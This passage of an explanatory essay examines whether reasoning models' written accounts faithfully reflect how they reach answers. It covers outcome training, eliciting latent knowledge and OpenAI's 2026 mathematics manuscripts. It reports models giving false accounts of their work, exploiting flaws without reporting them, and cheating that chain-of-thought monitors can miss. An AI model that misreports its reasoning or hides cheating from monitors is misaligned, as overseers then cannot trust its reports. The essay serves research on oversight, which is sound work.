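If right answers usually came with faithful reasoning, rewarding the answer would at least select for faithful text indirectly. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing right and wrong solutions from Qwen3-30B. They used a measure called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(the wrong solution is less faithful) − P(the right solution is less faithful)

Each probability refers to a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong solution. A delta of 1 would mean that wrong solutions were always less faithful, and 0 would mean no difference. The last column gives the correlation between the unfaithfulness of the final answer step and the model's uncertainty about that answer:

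| Questions | Delta, whole solution | Delta, final answer step | Correlation with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.64 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.80 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (combining facts) | −0.18 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

A delta of 0.19 means that the wrong solution was less faithful in about 59% of pairs. In mathematics, wrong solutions were slightly less faithful as a whole but slightly more faithful at the final step. On questions that combine facts, both differences were reversed. Other models showed no consistent relationship between correctness and faithfulness either, but the link with uncertainty appeared in every model and on every set of questions.

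Other cases differ on whether an outcome reward indirectly favours faithfulness, because they measure different things. Rewarding right answers would have favoured sound proofs when Claude 3.7 Sonnet retried its Putnam problems, but in the hint experiments right answers came with less complete accounts. The effect on faithfulness therefore depends on the task and on how the account fails.

### Separating the effect of training

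The direct evidence about outcome training comes from studies that measured the same model before and after it. They show that the training can increase the number of right answers that follow invalid text, as in some of the maze networks, that it can raise acknowledgement for a while, and that a model can learn to exploit a flaw without learning to report it. None of them found that outcome training reliably made accounts faithful or always made them worse.

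The claim that outcome training caused o3, GPT-5.6 Sol or Astra to give false accounts of their work is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because the reward doesn't depend on the account and so would allow failures like these. But imitation of human text and pressure on visible replies would allow many of the same failures, and the companies haven't published versions of these models that differ only in whether they had outcome training.

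Researchers could test the inference on a smaller scale. They could train some copies of one base model with a reward for the answer alone and others on worked examples until both kinds were equally accurate, and give them all problems containing the same hints. They would need several copies of each kind because single runs vary so much. If the copies trained on answers acknowledged the hints less often, outcome training would have made their accounts worse. If both kinds acknowledged the hints equally often, the cause would more likely be something they shared, such as the human text they had learned from.

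## Whether to trust the accounts of systems that outperform people

In most of the cases so far, the people who checked an account could solve the problem themselves, or had planted a hint and so knew one cause of the answer. They may have neither advantage when a model solves a problem that has defeated everyone else. A simple argument suggests that people should trust a model's account least on exactly those problems:

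1. Outcome training can produce methods that no person uses.
2. Models learn to describe methods largely from explanations that people wrote.
3. When a model's method is new, its account will therefore tend to describe a familiar one.
4. People who cannot solve the problem cannot easily notice.

Much of the evidence for this argument comes from easy tasks, and it supports some of the premises better than others.

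### How well the premises hold

The clearest evidence that rewarding results can produce new methods comes from chess. The program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human supervision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and concluded that it may have knowledge that human players lack.

Language models are different because they start from human text. Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding isn't the one taught in schools, but it seems to have come from predicting text, not from outcome training. In 2026, OpenAI's unreleased models proved results that mathematicians had not managed to prove, though some of the proofs extend known techniques. One of these proofs concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof builds on work from the 1980s,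 according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. But Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that many of the newer results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, and suggests that the models are creating new general tools. Even a conventional proof doesn't show how the model found it. The first premise is therefore well supported for a program that plays chess, and plausible for language models.

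The second premise is true of a model's initial training, which consists mostly of predicting human text. Later training can make it less true, so human explanations needn't determine every account a model gives. DeepSeek-AI put no constraint on R1-Zero's reasoning, so it could drift from human habits, and researchers have trained other models to state measured facts about their own computations.

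The inference that these systems will describe familiar methods rests mainly on Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1. That was one exchange with one model about a problem a child could solve, so applying it to research mathematics is an extrapolation. One reason to doubt it is that models have to write out long chains of dependent steps on hard problems, which puts more of the method in the text. Another is that a familiar method isn't always available. Carrying does give 95, so the answer is consistent with Haiku's explanation. But if a routine argument settled an open problem, someone would probably have found it already, so a model that presents a routine argument as its proof will usually leave a gap that a careful reader could find.

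Judgements lack that protection. The reasons for a chess move or a medical treatment support the choice without proving it, so a familiar reason is nearly always available. A model could choose a move for a reason no player has thought of and then write that the move controls the centre. The argument is therefore more worrying for advice than for proofs.

There is good evidence that people have trouble checking work beyond their own ability. For example, readers can't detect a correct hint by checking a solution's steps. In research mathematics, even experts may not be able to follow the steps. A mathematician at Monash University writes in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse* that a senior colleague tried to read a model's paper on one of his favourite problems and couldn't understand it.

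Exposing a false account can be much easier than solving the problem. The user who caught o3 inventing a primality test didn't need to know how to find a 512-bit prime, because checking whether a number is prime is quick. People could also see that Haiku's calculation kept arriving at whatever answer the user suggested, without working out the cosine themselves. People can detect some false accounts of work they couldn't do, provided they test the model and don't just read its account.

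### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), described a related problem before reasoning models existed. In its hypothetical example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program uses the predictions to choose actions whose results look good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks good whatever happens.

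Suppose the system guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. A person watching the footage still sees a diamond. The model may represent the theft internally, because it has to account for the picture to predict the footage. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train the model to report what it represents but the camera doesn't show.

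An obvious approach is to train a reporter, an additional network that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers for situations they can understand. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- A direct translator works out what the internal state represents about the diamond and reports it.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

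Write z for the model's internal state and v for the footage it predicts. Let t(z) be the answer according to the internal state, and h(v) the answer a person would give after watching the footage. If people's answers serve as the labels, the training error of a reporter R is:

error(R) = share of training examples where R's answer differs from h(v)

The human simulator always answers h(v), so its error is zero. The direct translator answers t(z), so its error is the share of examples where t(z) and h(v) differ. If people judge all 1,000 training examples correctly and the model also represents them correctly, both reporters get a perfect score. If a hidden trick misleads people in 10 of the examples, the direct translator is marked wrong on those 10, and training favours the human simulator. More examples of the same kind would not help, because the reporters differ only where people are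 mistaken.

A network trained to answer questions about a model's internal state could learn to translate that state or to predict what a person would say. When both fit the training data, it may learn whichever is easier. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In its example of a diamond kept in a vault, translation may be easy if some simple part of the internal state represents the diamond. If the model represents the vault in terms that correspond to no human concept, predicting what a person would say may be easier.

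One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. This seems to favour the direct translator over the human simulator, which gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose which situation fitting the footage to describe. Its answers would vary with the internal state without reporting what the state represents.

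According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, training a language model on questions with correct answers does not favor telling the truth over telling questioners what they think is true. The difference appears only when the questioner doesn't know the answer.

Haiku seems to have learned its explanation of 36 + 59 by imitation, without any training in reporting its own arithmetic. The explanation resembles a human simulator's answer, because most people would expect carrying and mark it as correct, but the cause is probably different. Christiano and colleagues consider a reporter that people train to tell the truth, where the training fails because the labels can't separate what is true from what people believe. Haiku's mistake therefore doesn't show which reporter such training would produce.

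The two problems also concern different facts. Christiano and colleagues want a model to report what it knows about the world, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera. Haiku gave the correct sum, 95, and was wrong only about its own method. Christiano and colleagues also assume that the model has the knowledge to report, but the steps of Haiku's addition may never have reached the part of the network that its reports depend on. The sum is therefore a good example of an account that matches what people expect instead of what happened inside the network, but it's weak evidence that a model would fail to report a stolen diamond.

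### When the account matters most

A false account can do less harm when people have other evidence for the result. For example, they can check a formally verified proof without relying on the model's account of it. In the programming language Lean, mathematicians write a statement and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every logical step. If Lean accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, whatever the model wrote about how it found the proof.

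People can check a prediction only later. Suppose a model makes 100 independent forecasts of local harvests and gives each an 80% chance of being right. If its confidence is justified, about 80 will come true, with a standard error of 4. If only 60 do, farmers will know that the model is overconfident, however good its reasons sounded. This check may come too late for the first farmers who acted on the forecasts, and it works only if someone measures the harvests reliably. With the tampered cameras, the check fails because the measurement is wrong.

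In other cases the account is the main evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a model advises the owners of an old dam to drain it before winter, and writes that pressure readings from 40 sensors point to a weak foundation. If the owners drain it, they will never find out whether it would have held. If the model ignored the sensors and followed an engineer's remark in one of the files, the owners will mistake one person's opinion for evidence from 40 sensors. The engineer and the advice may still be right, but the owners can't judge how strong the case for draining the dam is.

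### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

A single collection of results can include all of these situations. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, produced largely by a model it had not released. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The claimed results include full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

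One of these concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The model's 199-page paper claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros in only a thin, narrowing part of that region. Someone outside OpenAI repeated the Lean check successfully. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues think it is unlikely to mean something other than what the paper claims. As of 10 October, however, they knew of no confirmation that the formal statements in the collection as a whole matched the original problems.

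For the other 58%, readers have only the written proofs. A proof doesn't have to describe how the model found it, but without a formal version it is the main evidence for the result, and a false statement such as "the remaining cases are similar" can hide a gap. The number of problems attempted also means that a low error rate could produce many wrong results. If the model had written a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the problems it couldn't solve, about 37 of the 372 results would be wrong, unless OpenAI had caught them first.

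Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. One contained a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. News reports disagree about who found the error in the withdrawn papers. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

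Errors can spread because the manuscripts rely on one another. A paper on whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results in the collection. If each of the three had an independent 90% chance of being right, the paper's result would have a 73% chance of being fully proved.

Outside checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. At the end of November, Infobae still cited an informed forecast by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that was not based on checking every proof. He expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors,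 possibly serious ones.

No proof checker can test how the model found these results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company is publishing ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and Leech and colleagues object that OpenAI wrongly labels them reasoning traces in its repository. OpenAI also told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, treats such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Here the account comes from the company instead of the model, but readers are in the same position as the owners of the dam.

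### A verified proof beside a different written one

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It published a paper and a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's paper with the Lean proof and found that they contain different arguments.

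They explain how this can happen with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The claim that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1 is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of it, based on this factorisation:

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

The factorisation in the original argument is wrong, because at x = 0 the right-hand side is −1, while p(0) is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, Astra returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², instead. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the supposed translation could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

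The usual procedure allows a model's Lean proof to differ from its written one. The model uses the written proof as a guide and revises the Lean version until Lean accepts it. Nothing tests whether the reasoning is still the same, and if the written proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one. Outcome training has the same weakness because it rewards correct answers without checking the reasoning behind them.

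In the Navier–Stokes paper, a lemma bounds the size of a function after an operation called N⁻¹, which reverses a certain kind of differentiation. The paper and the Lean code give different bounds:

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ measures the largest size of F and its derivatives up to order m, and C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F. The Lean version needs control of one more derivative, so it proves a weaker result than the paper claims. For another estimate, the Lean version and the paper differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

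Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The study by Bastounis and colleagues also compares one text with another, not with the model's internal computation, so it doesn't show that the model misdescribed its own method. It does show that people can verify a result without having a verified explanation of why it is true.

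Some mathematical work now depends on accepting results without fully understanding their proofs. OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills result on 26 October, and five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint reports that they checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Their approach is reasonable for deciding whether the theorem is true, and any remaining doubt concerns the formal statement and the checking software. Anthropic's Lean code for a November proof of another long-standing conjecture passed three independently written checkers, so a software fault is much less likely to explain why it passed.

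### Knowing when a method will fail

A theorem is true regardless of how a model found it, but most people who use a model want to use it again for other problems. A false account of how the model solved one problem can mislead them about which others it will get wrong.

Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches the correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then explains the diagnosis with textbook medicine. Suppose such a model is right about 95% of patients who resemble its training cases and 60% of those who don't. At a hospital where nearly all patients are of the familiar kind, doctors will see that it is right about 95% of the time. If they believe the textbook explanation, they will expect much the same at another hospital with the same diseases. But if 40% of the patients there are unfamiliar, its accuracy will be:

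0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%

The doctors will also look for errors in the wrong patients, double-checking those whose symptoms don't fit the textbook instead of those who differ from the patients in the training data. An accurate account, such as "this resembles cases I have seen", would have been more useful to them, even though it sounds less impressive.

The same problem can affect mathematics when people reuse part of a proof. A mathematician might use the bound with four extra derivatives from the Navier–Stokes paper in new work, believing that Lean had verified it, when Lean verified only the weaker bound. The new proof could fail where it uses the stronger bound, even though the original theorem is true.

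### Learning from AlphaZero without asking it

AlphaZero doesn't produce language, so it can't misdescribe how it plays. Schut and colleagues developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from the program. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

This suggests that people can learn some of what a superhuman system has learned, even if no person had discovered it. It also provides a better test of an explanation than whether it sounds right. If a concept helps grandmasters find good moves in positions they haven't seen before, it contains something useful about chess.

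The evidence is still limited, since there were only four players, and their improvement on positions chosen to illustrate a concept doesn't show that they would use it in a game. A grandmaster might also find good moves for different reasons from AlphaZero's, in which case her chess would have improved without showing anyone how the program works.

Schut and colleagues also had advantages that researchers studying a language model may lack. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and a position fits on one board. A model that advises on dams or medical treatment uses many kinds of information, and researchers can't measure improvement unless they know which advice was good. The approach should transfer most easily to subjects where people can check answers but have trouble finding them. Mathematics is a promising example.

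### Explanation or useful evidence

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is an explanation only if someone has verified it by other means. They set four conditions: changing a step should be able to affect the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the stated reasoning, the text should include every critical cause, and the reasoning should meet the standards of its subject, such as logic or law. The last condition is questionable because an accurate report of a bad argument would fail it, even though the report would show a reader exactly what went wrong. Barez and colleagues first say this condition isn't strict, since a model may really have reasoned badly, but then treat all four as necessary.

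They also answer the objection that people rationalise too. They argue that in critical work others can check what people say against documents and licences, and that people don't normally undergo training that separates their words from their thoughts. Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's mind. These are good reasons to ask more of models. The first also suggests that records and tests of performance could partly substitute for a faithful explanation, since they are much of the reason people trust a doctor who can't fully explain her judgement.

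Other researchers value imperfect accounts as evidence. An explanation that doesn't describe how the model reached a correct diagnosis can still help a doctor verify it. Chains of thought have also helped METR and Redwood Research investigate misbehaviour by models.

A simple calculation shows how both positions can be right. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks. When it cheats, a monitor finds signs of cheating in its reasoning 60% of the time, and when it doesn't, the monitor raises a false alarm 1% of the time. The probability of cheating is then:

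after an alarm: 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.009) = 87%

after no alarm: 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.891) = 4%

The model's account is far from complete, but an alarm from a monitor reading it is strong evidence of cheating. The lack of an alarm is only mildly reassuring, and almost worthless if the model mentions its cheating less often. If the monitor found signs in only 5% of cheating cases, the probability of cheating after no alarm would be 9.6%, barely lower than before anyone read the text. People can therefore use an unfaithful account to find problems even when it is too incomplete to rule them out.

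*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* makes a narrower argument than its title suggests. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chains of thought for monitoring and communication, but not to treat them as sufficient evidence of how a model works. They also doubt that more capable models will solve the problem by themselves, since better explanations may only be more plausible. But they go too far in saying there is no evidence that training for better performance also encourages more faithful explanations, because Anthropic measured a modest improvement in faithfulness early in outcome training.

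Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone who presents a chain of thought as an explanation report tests of its faithfulness. Some of these tests remain possible for systems that outperform people. For example, an experimenter could add a hint to an unsolved problem and check whether the model reports its influence, since this doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. The test would cover only the hint, and a model that reported it every time might still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning.
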